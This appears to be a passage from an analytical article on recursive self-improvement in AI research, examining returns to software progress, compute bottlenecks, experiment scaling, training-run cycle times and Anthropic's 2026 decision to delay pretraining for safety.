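Duplicated effort affects how quickly progress accelerates, as well as whether it does. Davidson and Houlden assume that λ is 0.6 and that research labour and experiment compute each contribute half of software progress. Under these assumptions, doubling the number of AI researchers raises the pace of progress by only 23%. At r = 1.2, each doubling of software would then take 0.97 times as long as the last, compared with 0.87 in the simpler calculation. The doubling time would halve only after software had improved about a millionfold.

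Faster researchers avoid some of this loss. In Davidson and Houlden's model, progress would be 2.8 times as fast if a lab replaced each of its people with 30 equally able AI researchers working at human speed. If each of those 30 also thought 30 times as fast, progress would be 15 times as fast. A fast researcher can use the result of one step to choose the next, while many slow ones working at the same time may all try the same thing. An efficiency gain that makes AI think faster therefore speeds up research more than one that only allows more copies.

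### Limits to efficiency

No method will let a pocket calculator do the work of a research team, so r must eventually fall to zero. How long an acceleration could last depends on how much efficiency can improve before then. Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning, which they estimate takes 10²⁴ FLOP over a lifetime. If the first system that can do all AI research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, matching human efficiency would be a 10,000-fold improvement.

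They then consider how far learning could improve beyond the human brain, for example through better teaching material or far more data. They estimate the total room for improvement at six to sixteen factors of ten, a range they call a massive uncertainty that involves a fair amount of guesswork. If a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP (more than most Claude models of 2026 used) could do all the research, efficiency could improve only a hundredfold before reaching the human level.

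Returns would fall well before software reached its limits. In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2 and software is eleven factors of ten from the limit, r drops below 1 after about a 70-fold improvement in training efficiency. Progress then slows, though it can remain fast for some time. The assumption of a steady fall is a guess too. Returns could stay high until software is close to the limit, or the easy gains could run out much earlier.

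### One-off gains and sustained acceleration

AI could speed up research for a while without causing an explosion of progress, and Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. First, there may be little room for improvement. Code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, however many AI systems work on it. Second, AI may improve only one part of a process. If two parts of training use equal amounts of compute and AI can reduce the compute used by only one of them, the total can never fall by more than half.

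Such gains are likely to come first in work that is easy to check. An AI system can rewrite a piece of code, measure its speed and try again thousands of times a day. Judging a new model architecture takes much longer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers the possibility that progress accelerates only in algorithms and other tasks with clear measures of success. AI could then quickly get better at improving its own training but improve more slowly at most paid work, where progress may depend on data that is slow to collect.

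Progress can come in a large burst even if it slows down from the start. Eth and Davidson consider an r of 0.7, at which each doubling of software efficiency takes longer than the last. If full automation has cut the first doubling to one month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would become about 32 times as efficient in ten months. They compare this very roughly with the current yearly improvement from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

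For that reason, the size of the initial jump may matter as much as r in the first year. Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation would make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They based that range on surveys of researchers, estimates of specific savings and their own growth model. In their simulations, AI made more than three years of progress at the recent pace within one year about 60% of the time, and more than ten years of progress 20% of the time. These odds apply only after AI can do all AI research, and only if people don't pause to check its work.

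## Whether experiments run short of computing power

Adding AI systems that do research speeds up progress only if the lab can test their ideas. Developers can rarely predict from theory which changes will improve a language model, so they need chips to train models with and without a change and compare the results. If the number of chips is fixed, extra AI researchers may have to wait for them, and a software intelligence explosion would then stall no matter how many AI researchers the lab could run. Planning experiments better would help for a while. But as the easy ideas run out, each new one takes more experiments to find, and a lab that has already eliminated waste can't run the extra experiments on the same chips.

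AI systems that do research need chips too, and every chip a lab uses to run them is one it can't use for experiments. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI systems that write code for the company had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share was probably tiny at first.

### A ceiling on the pace of progress

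Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other:

Y = [aL^ρ + (1−a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, L is research labour (people and AI together) and K is experiment compute, each equal to 1 at today's level. The weight a measures the importance of labour, and ρ determines how well one input can substitute for the other. The more common measure of this is the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a lab that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. The two inputs replace each other easily when σ is above 1, but each is of limited use without the other when σ is below 1. Tadepalli uses σ for substitution between research tasks instead, so the value of 0.61 does not apply here.

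When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Only the compute term remains, and it sets a ceiling:

highest possible Y = (1−a)^(1/ρ) × K

With a = 0.5 and today's compute, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5) = 32 at ρ = −0.2 and 0.5^(−2) = 4 at ρ = −0.5. Even unlimited numbers of AI researchers could make progress no more than 32 or 4 times as fast. The formula also gives the pace on the way there:

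| ρ | σ | Pace with 10× labour | With 100× | With 1,000× | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3× | 3.3× | 3.8× | 4× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 10× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0× | 7.7× | 18× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× | no limit |

The value of σ hardly matters with ten times the labour, but with a thousand times it makes the difference between doubling the pace of progress and multiplying it by 32. The table also leaves out duplicated effort. If doubling all research input makes progress only 1.5 times as fast, as in the earlier example with λ = 0.6, a ceiling of 32 falls to 8.

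The ceiling rises in proportion to K, so efficiency gains can raise it. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality. The same chips can then run twice as many experiments at that quality, which doubles both effective experiment compute and the ceiling. If efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for experiments and for AI labour at the same rate, L and K grow together and Y grows with them, whatever the value of σ. Whether progress accelerates then depends only on the returns to software research, r. If the compute needed for experiments falls more slowly than the compute needed for AI labour, and σ is below 1, experiments limit the rate of progress.

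Sceptics reply that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs. A lab usually uses efficiency gains to train a better model with the same compute. A full-size test of the next idea therefore takes as much compute as before, and the lab can run no more of these tests than it could last year.

### Two opposite estimates from the same labs

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. If a lab buys the cheapest mix of researchers and compute that does the job, its response to prices reveals σ:

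ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is the wage and p is the price of compute. With K as raw research compute, they estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34). At that value, if the price of compute halved relative to wages, a lab would use six times as much compute per researcher. Labour and compute would replace each other easily, and a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, which they defined as its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

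The two versions give different results because one uses the price of a unit of computation and the other uses the price of a frontier-sized experiment. Labs came to spend a growing share of their research money on compute. Computation had become far cheaper relative to wages, so by the first measure, the growing share means that labs were using compute to replace something else. But training runs grew so quickly that a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive relative to wages. By that measure, labs spent a larger share on experiments even as the price rose, which means they probably couldn't do without them.

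The choice of version changes the condition for an explosion. With σ above 1, Whitfill and Wu's condition is that r exceeds 1. With σ below 1 and a fixed supply of experiments, an explosion requires new ideas to get easier to find as software improves. If they did, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

The data are too weak to settle the matter, because nobody outside the labs knows how much compute each one used for research each year. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI had spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab and year. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor throughout, the estimates would not be affected, but an error that changed over time could distort both. The near-frontier version is more sensitive to such an error, because a fixed ratio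 keeps the number of frontier experiments constant. Epoch AI's figures imply a very different ratio for OpenAI in 2024, with about nine dollars spent on other research compute for each dollar spent on final training runs. Part of the gap may arise because some accounts count large experiments as training.

Other inputs are rough too. The staff counts include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the raw-compute estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold, and too close to it to show which side the true value is on. The near-frontier estimate never rose above 0.13 in any of the checks. Whitfill and Wu also point out that if raw compute were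 the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer. This favours the near-frontier version, although they had to assume its key variable.

### Why factories may be a poor guide

Before that study, the debate relied on estimates from the rest of the economy, which Tom Davidson discusses in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). These estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap progress at somewhere between 2 and 100 times today's pace. One well-known estimate of σ for American manufacturing is 0.7, which would put the cap at five or six times. Davidson thinks such figures greatly understate how far AI labour could replace compute.

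One reason is that automated research could raise the ratio of labour to capital by a factor of thousands, whereas in the studies it typically varied by a factor of about two. Studies that cover longer periods also find easier substitution, perhaps because firms eventually redesign production around whatever has become abundant. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could redesign a laboratory in days or weeks. Economic studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher.

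These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figures, but the figures could be wrong in either direction. Redesigning a laboratory helps only if it is possible to learn as much from fewer chips. Davidson also argues that a ceiling below ten is implausible, because unlimited talent could do so much to choose better experiments and make them smaller. He bases that judgement on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

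He answers the point about near-frontier experiments by noting that for ten years training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world could run fell sharply. If those experiments were the limit, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. This argument is weaker than it looks because much of the measured progress came from methods whose gains grow with scale, so larger training runs alone would have kept the measured rate up.

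Davidson adds that labs have several ways to improve AI and need only one that uses little compute. For example, they could improve the software that lets a model use tools, or have models produce better training data. But the gains from each method may have a low limit, and nobody knows how much the low-compute methods can improve AI.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and expects the choice within that range to matter little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. It seems to matter sooner in the table, where a thousandfold increase in labour makes progress 32 times as fast with ρ at 0 but only 10 times as fast at −0.2. He tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware, despite the limits on experiments.

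### Better-chosen experiments

A researcher who picks experiments well needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much compute this skill saves, using eight research tasks such as choosing training text and improving a small language model. The AI model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI system writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, and the best human attempt on each task served as the standard.

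Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it matched the experts in less than half the computing time. In the formula, this is equivalent to multiplying K by 2.3, which raises the ceiling by the same factor. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, so if this skill carried over to frontier research, it would add more to effective experiment compute than new chips do.

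AI labour can also substitute directly for some experiment compute when a model thinks more between experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep working between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model began to predict results and to set conditions for stopping a run early. Its compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, and the total cost rose by 53%. The interval for that factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is consistent with no gain.

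The tasks are much easier to learn from than frontier research because each fits on one chip and returns a reliable score within minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the compute multipliers of two models fell by half or more, though four tasks are too few for a firm result. The best human researchers measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, which Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did. The compute multiplier was doubling every three months, but the quality of the models' final results relative to the experts' took 14.6 months to double, so much of the recent gain comes from reaching good results sooner, and less from reaching better ones.

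Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, tested a narrower version of the same skill. They gave a research agent a second model that predicts which of many proposed solutions is worth running. The agent's average score on a set of machine-learning problems rose modestly, from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the second model could also run small pilot experiments.

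### A threefold cut in the returns

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill worked through the case between the two estimates, with σ equal to 1, where fixed compute slows research but doesn't impose a ceiling. They reasoned that if labs spend sensibly, each input's share of spending reflects how much it contributes, and they put compute's share at about two thirds. Research input then grows as L^(1/3) × K^(2/3), where L is the number of researchers and K is compute. With K fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises research input by only 26%, and the returns to software research fall to a third of their former value.

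A cut of that size lowers Ho and Whitfill's central estimates from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. Their estimate based on OpenAI's growth in staff and compute falls from about 0.96 to 0.32. All three reduced estimates are well below the threshold of 1. If labour and compute contributed equally, as Davidson assumes, the returns would only halve, and the figure for language models would be 0.95. Both calculations hold K fixed, but efficiency gains that reduce the compute experiments need would undo part of the cut.

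Existing records can't determine σ, so Ho and Whitfill propose experiments. A lab could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much each group discovers. It could also test how well algorithms from small training runs work in large ones, and measure how much progress comes from data. They acknowledge that few organisations have enough compute for tests at frontier scale, which need as much as a frontier training run.

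In September 2026, researchers had still not run the central trial, which would give research teams random amounts of both labour and compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published that month, suggests this trial and calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, although both are among its nine authors. It notes that using AI agents as the labour would be cheaper. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

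*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a trial. The researchers let AI agents improve a smaller model by changing its training data, training settings and surrounding software. The agents paid for training, testing and other computing from a fixed budget. Doubling that budget from $500 to $1,000 improved the result in three of the four combinations of agent and benchmark tested. More compute evidently helped, but four cases give no estimate of σ, and the researchers did not vary labour separately.

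In July 2026, METR set AI agents to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most attempts. METR considers its set-up wasteful because the agents had continuous use of four machines full of H100 chips. Even so, when AI agents do the research, experiments can easily cost more than running the agents.

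### What past ideas cost to test

Many important ideas needed very little compute at first. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would cost roughly $64 at the prices assumed earlier. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training at all. Most of these nine do the same mathematics faster, so a developer can check them without training a whole model, though some need many chips for a short time.

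About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and a similar share would have been possible on just eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

However, among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the total per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval: 1.9 to 3.4), far faster than chips get cheaper. On that trend, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, or about $1.6 million per innovation at the same prices. Researchers may have used more compute because they had more, so the trend doesn't show that new ideas require it. Even if they do, a frontier lab could afford many experiments of that size. The roughly $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute outside final runs in 2024 would pay for nearly 3,000.

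Barnett's totals leave out two large uses of computing power. The first is failed experiments, which papers seldom describe. The second is checking whether an idea still helps in a large model, since many papers report tests only on small ones. For a frontier lab, that check can take more computing power than all the original research.

### Whether small results carry over

The cost of experiments depends mainly on how small a test can be and still predict what happens at full size. OpenAI spent nine dollars on other research compute for every dollar it spent on final training runs. For each final run, that would pay for nine full-size tests, 900 tests at 1% of the size, or 9,000 at 0.1%. Hundreds of thousands of AI researchers would have plenty to do if the smallest tests are reliable, but most of their ideas would go untested if only full-size tests are.

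Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier version includes a factor x for how much smaller than a full training run an experiment can be. If a lab could learn all it needs from runs a thousandth of the size, x would be 1,000. A larger x raises the ceiling, but the ceiling remains as long as x is constant. To keep accelerating on fixed chips with σ below 1, a lab would have to either learn from smaller and smaller fractions of a full training run, or stop making its models more capable for a time and use its efficiency gains to reduce the compute each experiment needs.

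Small experiments have sometimes produced useful results. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, began in the NanoGPT contest, where a run now takes less than two minutes. METR notes that developers have since adopted it widely. But a lab that ran only small tests would have missed the Chinchilla correction.

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 published changes to the Transformer on models with 1.2 billion parameters, using the same data and training settings. Only two gave improvements clearly greater than chance. The study then tried twelve of the changes at 3 billion parameters. Training broke down for three, including one of the two that had clearly helped, although different settings might have prevented this. The other nine still helped or hurt as they had in the smaller model, but the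 helpful ones ranked in a different order. A lab could thus use a small run to identify which ideas were worth keeping, but not which was best or whether a larger model would train at all.

Researchers who measure only loss can also miss a large drop in accuracy. One change in the same study raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered average accuracy on twelve tests by 16 percentage points.

Post-training has a similar problem. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares eight algorithms on models of four sizes, up to 7 billion parameters, in about 240 training runs. The ranking of the algorithms changed with model size. Even the largest of these models is far smaller than a frontier model, so the study can't show whether the ranking stops changing at larger sizes.

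Choosing training data from small runs seems to be harder still. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that small runs, used with care, can already guide changes to a model but have limited power to predict the effects of changing the data. Lower loss is a good sign of greater capability when the data stays the same, but it may not be when the data changes. Even a modest change of scale can reverse a result. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a model with 35 million parameters did better after seeing a set of Wikipedia-based text 36 times than after seeing it 24 times, while a model with 80 million parameters did better with 24.

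Researchers can make small runs more informative, sometimes with very little extra compute. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) draws on more than 20,000 training runs. With ordinary settings, the rankings of training datasets from small models only roughly matched those from larger models, with a rank correlation below 0.75. The match improved substantially when the small models' parameters were adjusted in much smaller steps. This increases x without new chips, and AI researchers might find more improvements like it. They would need such improvements most for experiments on data, because in Patel and Han's experiments newer data reduced the compute needed by much more than newer training recipes did.

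## How long one round of improvement takes

A lab with enough chips to test every idea still has to wait for the tests to finish. Cycle time is the calendar time from an idea to an improved model that the lab uses in the next round of research. The growth formula behind the estimates of r leaves out cycle time. Cost depends on how many GPU-hours the lab uses, not how long it takes to use them. At $2 per GPU-hour, training a small model on one chip for three months costs about $4,300, while running 200,000 chips for one day costs $9.6 million.

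### From an idea to the next researcher

A round begins when a person or an AI system proposes a change and writes the code for it. Labs don't publish how long this takes. The first test can be very short, since a run in the NanoGPT contest takes less than two minutes. If the change helps, the lab tries it at larger sizes. With H100 chips at 35% utilisation, as in the earlier example, the computing takes this long:

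| Size of the run | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 8 | 1 hour |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1,000 | 48 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | 10,000 | 8 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 100,000 | 3.3 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 200,000 | 84 days |

Even a test that uses a fiftieth of the final run's compute can finish within days if the lab gives it enough chips. But 25 such tests, run one after another, would occupy half of the 200,000-chip cluster for all 84 days. Large tests therefore take long mainly because they have to share the chips.

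Pretraining usually takes months. DeepSeek's published GPU-hours imply that pretraining V3 took 54 days on 2,048 chips. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 H100s, so the run's 30.84 million GPU-hours took at least 80 days.

Post-training used to be quick by comparison, but reinforcement learning (RL) has changed that. DeepSeek-V3's post-training used 5,000 GPU-hours, which would have taken less than three hours on the full cluster. If a fifth of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP goes into RL at 10% utilisation, pretraining takes 67 days and RL another 59, so the run lasts about 125 days instead of 84.

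The lab then evaluates the model and lets its own researchers use it, sometimes well before customers can. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. Release dates are therefore a poor guide to when the next round starts.

The time between new models is also a poor measure of how long a round takes, because labs work on several rounds at once. A lab that begins a new round every 30 days can produce a model every month even if each round takes 100 days. Each model then contains ideas that are more than three months old, and the research behind those ideas relied on even older models.

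### What sets the length of a training run

The 400 million GPU-hours in the earlier example take about 167 days on 100,000 chips, and half as long on 200,000 if utilisation stays the same. But utilisation tends to fall as a cluster grows, because the chips spend more time exchanging data.

Training is also a sequence of updates, each starting from the parameters the last one produced. If every update uses a batch of 60 million tokens, a run on 41 trillion tokens needs about 680,000 updates. To finish in 84 days, it must complete one every ten or eleven seconds. A lab can reduce the number of updates by using bigger batches, but beyond some size a bigger batch hardly improves the update.

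In RL, the delay can come from the task itself. If each attempt at a long software task takes five hours and the model has to learn from 200 successive sets of attempts, the attempts alone take 42 days. More chips let a lab run more attempts at once, but they don't shorten any attempt. Labs can start the next set before the model has finished learning from the last, but those attempts then come from a slightly outdated version of the model.

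There is also a limit to how long a run is worth making, because a lab that starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose it needs a model by a certain date, and the effective compute it can get per day grows by a factor of g a year until the run starts. A run of L years then yields effective compute in proportion to L × g^(−L), which is greatest when

L = 1/ln(g)

Faster progress is a reason to make runs shorter. The best length for a run is about 11 months if g is 3 and about five months if g is 10. It would be 53 days if progress were a thousandfold a year.

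Epoch AI uses a model of this kind, with trends in algorithms, hardware prices and training budgets, to estimate the longest sensible training run. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* tests an earlier version of the model and finds two of its assumptions false. Past runs were shorter than all but the strictest of the model's predicted limits, but the data did not support its account of how researchers choose a run's length, so the model is more useful as an upper limit than as a forecast.

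### What labs do with a saving

When a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, a lab can use the saving in several ways:

| Use of the saving | Chips | Length | Cost at $2 an hour | Effective compute, in units of the old method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 200,000 | 84 days | $800 million | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Shorter run | 200,000 | 42 days | $400 million | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
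| Smaller cluster | 100,000 | 84 days | $400 million | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Better model | 200,000 | 84 days | $800 million | 10²⁷ FLOP |

In principle, a short run on a large cluster costs the same to rent as a longer run on a smaller one. In practice, the shorter run often costs more, because utilisation falls in very large clusters and chips rented at short notice are expensive.

Labs have mostly chosen better models. Epoch AI examined 38 language models released after 2020 that were among the five largest by compute when they came out, and found that training runs had become longer. Longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027. Training compute would then grow more slowly unless labs added chips faster or spread a run over several clusters.

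How long labs have trained their models in the past may not be a good guide to how long a lab will train them once its AI systems do the research. A few extra weeks of training used to delay some sales, but if the new model will also do research, they delay its discoveries as well.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from speeding up only part of a process. If that part takes a fraction f of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

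1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Take a 100-day round with 60 days of machine time and 40 days of other work, such as writing code, analysing results and making decisions. The split is invented, because no lab publishes one. Making the 40 days ten times faster gives only a 1.56-fold gain:

| Change | Machine time | Other work | Whole round | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 40 days | 100 days | 1.00× |
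| Other work ten times faster | 60 days | 4 days | 64 days | 1.56× |
| Other work takes no time | 60 days | 0 days | 60 days | 1.67× |
| Machine time halved | 30 days | 40 days | 70 days | 1.43× |
| Machine time halved and other work ten times faster | 30 days | 4 days | 34 days | 2.94× |

Automation makes shorter runs more valuable. Halving the machine time speeds up the original round 1.43-fold and the automated round 1.88-fold, from 64 days to 34. A lab doesn't get this speedup if it uses all its efficiency gains to build better models instead of shortening its runs.

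The law assumes that the work in a round stays the same. AI researchers who would otherwise be idle during a 60-day run could improve the data for the next run or use small tests to find which parts of that run are unnecessary. Each round might then take nearly as long as before but achieve more. Experiment compute still limits how many of those tests they can run.

### Improvements that don't need a new base model

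Many improvements take much less time than pretraining a new model. Engineers can give a research agent better tools or instructions in an afternoon. If they make the software that runs the agent twice as fast, the same chips can run twice as many agents as soon as the new code is deployed. Further post-training takes longer, but it starts from an existing base model.

Small improvements compound quickly when they come often. Twelve weekly gains of 5% produce a 1.8-fold improvement, nearly as much as one doubling at the end of a twelve-week run. The agents also benefit from the early gains during those twelve weeks.

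Ivanov's comparison of models with equally good base models suggests that these short loops can account for a good deal of progress. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to limit how well models may predict text. Pachocki acknowledges, among other problems, that such a limit would not cover advances made outside pretraining.

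Gains from faster code and from RL both have limits, so it is unclear how long the short rounds could continue without a new base model. A better base model may allow more gains of both kinds, so a lab would probably run many short rounds within each long one.

### Whether retraining would block an acceleration

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, finds that retraining would slow a software intelligence explosion but not necessarily stop it. The note examines the objection that if every major advance required a new model trained from scratch, the explosion could never go faster than one training run at a time.

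The total time for several rounds of improvement depends on whether training runs get shorter. Suppose the first run takes 100 days. If later runs take just as long, ten rounds will take at least 1,000 days, no matter how good the AI researchers become. If each run is 20% shorter than the last, any number of runs will take no more than 500 days in total.

Shortening training runs uses up some of the efficiency gain. If a round doubles training efficiency and the lab makes its next run 20% shorter on the same chips, a 1.6-fold gain is left for a better model instead of a twofold one. In the growth formula, progress then accelerates only if r exceeds 1 divided by the share of each doubling (on a logarithmic scale) that still goes into better models. At r = 1.2, the lab can use up to a sixth of each doubling to shorten its runs, which makes them at most 11% shorter per doubling. At Tadepalli's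 central estimate of 1.07, the limit is about 4%. By this calculation, which treats every gain as a gain in training efficiency, an r above 1 always leaves some room to shorten runs, but an r barely above 1 would produce very slow acceleration.

Forethought's retraining note also uses a spreadsheet model to estimate the delay:

| Length of the first training run | Duration of the explosion compared with no retraining | Duration in calendar time, except with very extreme assumptions |
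|---|---|---|
| 100 days | About 3 times as long | More than 10 months |
| 30 days | About twice as long | More than 7 months |

These delays are longer than those in the note's theoretical analysis, which assumes that labs gradually shorten their runs as the explosion approaches, so runs are already very short when the fastest progress begins. The spreadsheet instead starts with runs of 100 or 30 days at that point.

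Which version is more realistic depends on what labs do beforehand, and so far they have made training runs longer. A lab that expected AI to take over its research could quickly switch to runs half as long if it accepted a somewhat weaker model. It would have to weigh that loss against getting the new AI researchers six weeks sooner.

### Quick checks in mathematics and AI research

Long training runs matter less if most discoveries come from tests that finish quickly. Mathematics shows how fast AI can progress when it can check its own work. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points to the Millennium Prize problem that an AI system solved in 88 hours. He had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. Partly because of AI's results in mathematics, he now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers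 within a couple of years, possibly within months.

Patel accepts that current systems are much better at solving well-defined problems than at asking new questions, but he argues that this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a long list of settled conjectures is of little use to them without new ideas. An AI lab mainly wants a method that trains a better model, even if nobody can explain why it works. Persistent searching and combining ideas from different fields could therefore be very productive in AI research.

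His example is the Transformer. Researchers had used attention, its central mechanism, before the 2017 paper introduced the design. According to Patel, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. The case fits the argument well because the paper's experiments were very cheap. But much of the Transformer's advantage appeared only in larger runs, so a cheap search could have found the design without showing how valuable it was.

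Cindy Wu objected that AI can improve a score only after somebody has defined a good one, and that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures a model can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replies that AI research has many such measures. Labs can check how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He adds that real advances tend to show up on several measures at once, as the Transformer did when researchers extended it from translation to other kinds of text and to images.

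Using several measures is a reasonable defence against gaming. A lab that looked only at loss might have kept the change that sharply lowered accuracy in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. But using several measures does not fully answer Wu, because somebody has to choose which ones to trust, and the right choice may change as models learn new kinds of work.

Checks in AI research also take longer than in mathematics and are less conclusive. A computer can often check a formal proof in minutes, and a correct proof stays correct. To measure a training method, a lab has to train a model, and a good result at 10¹⁹ FLOP may not hold at 10²⁵. Patel's argument is strongest for faster code and other improvements that a lab can measure immediately, and weakest for methods whose value appears only at full scale.

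Some mathematics is slow to judge too. A chapter of the Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, suggests that the value of conceptual breakthroughs can take a century to become clear. If AI research needs such concepts, the field's fast checks may steer automated researchers towards smaller improvements.

### The deliberate delays of 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude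 model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Amodei proposed a legally required wait for the whole industry, initially 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects with its model of automated AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median delays for two milestones, AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model separately to estimate the delay to superintelligence:

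| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (60-day wait) |

Lifland reports that the six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, and thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is so short because research continues while pretraining is postponed, so Anthropic loses only the extra progress the new model would have brought during those weeks. If the model would have made research 5% to 7% faster, Anthropic would lose 2 to 3 days of progress by going six weeks without it.

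The postponed run can also make up some of the lost time. If methods improve threefold a year, a run that starts six weeks later needs about 12% less compute for the same result, which would shorten an 84-day run by ten days. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) calls the stock of unused improvements an algorithmic overhang. For this reason, annawang proposes restricting the use of new models without delaying the training of their successors.

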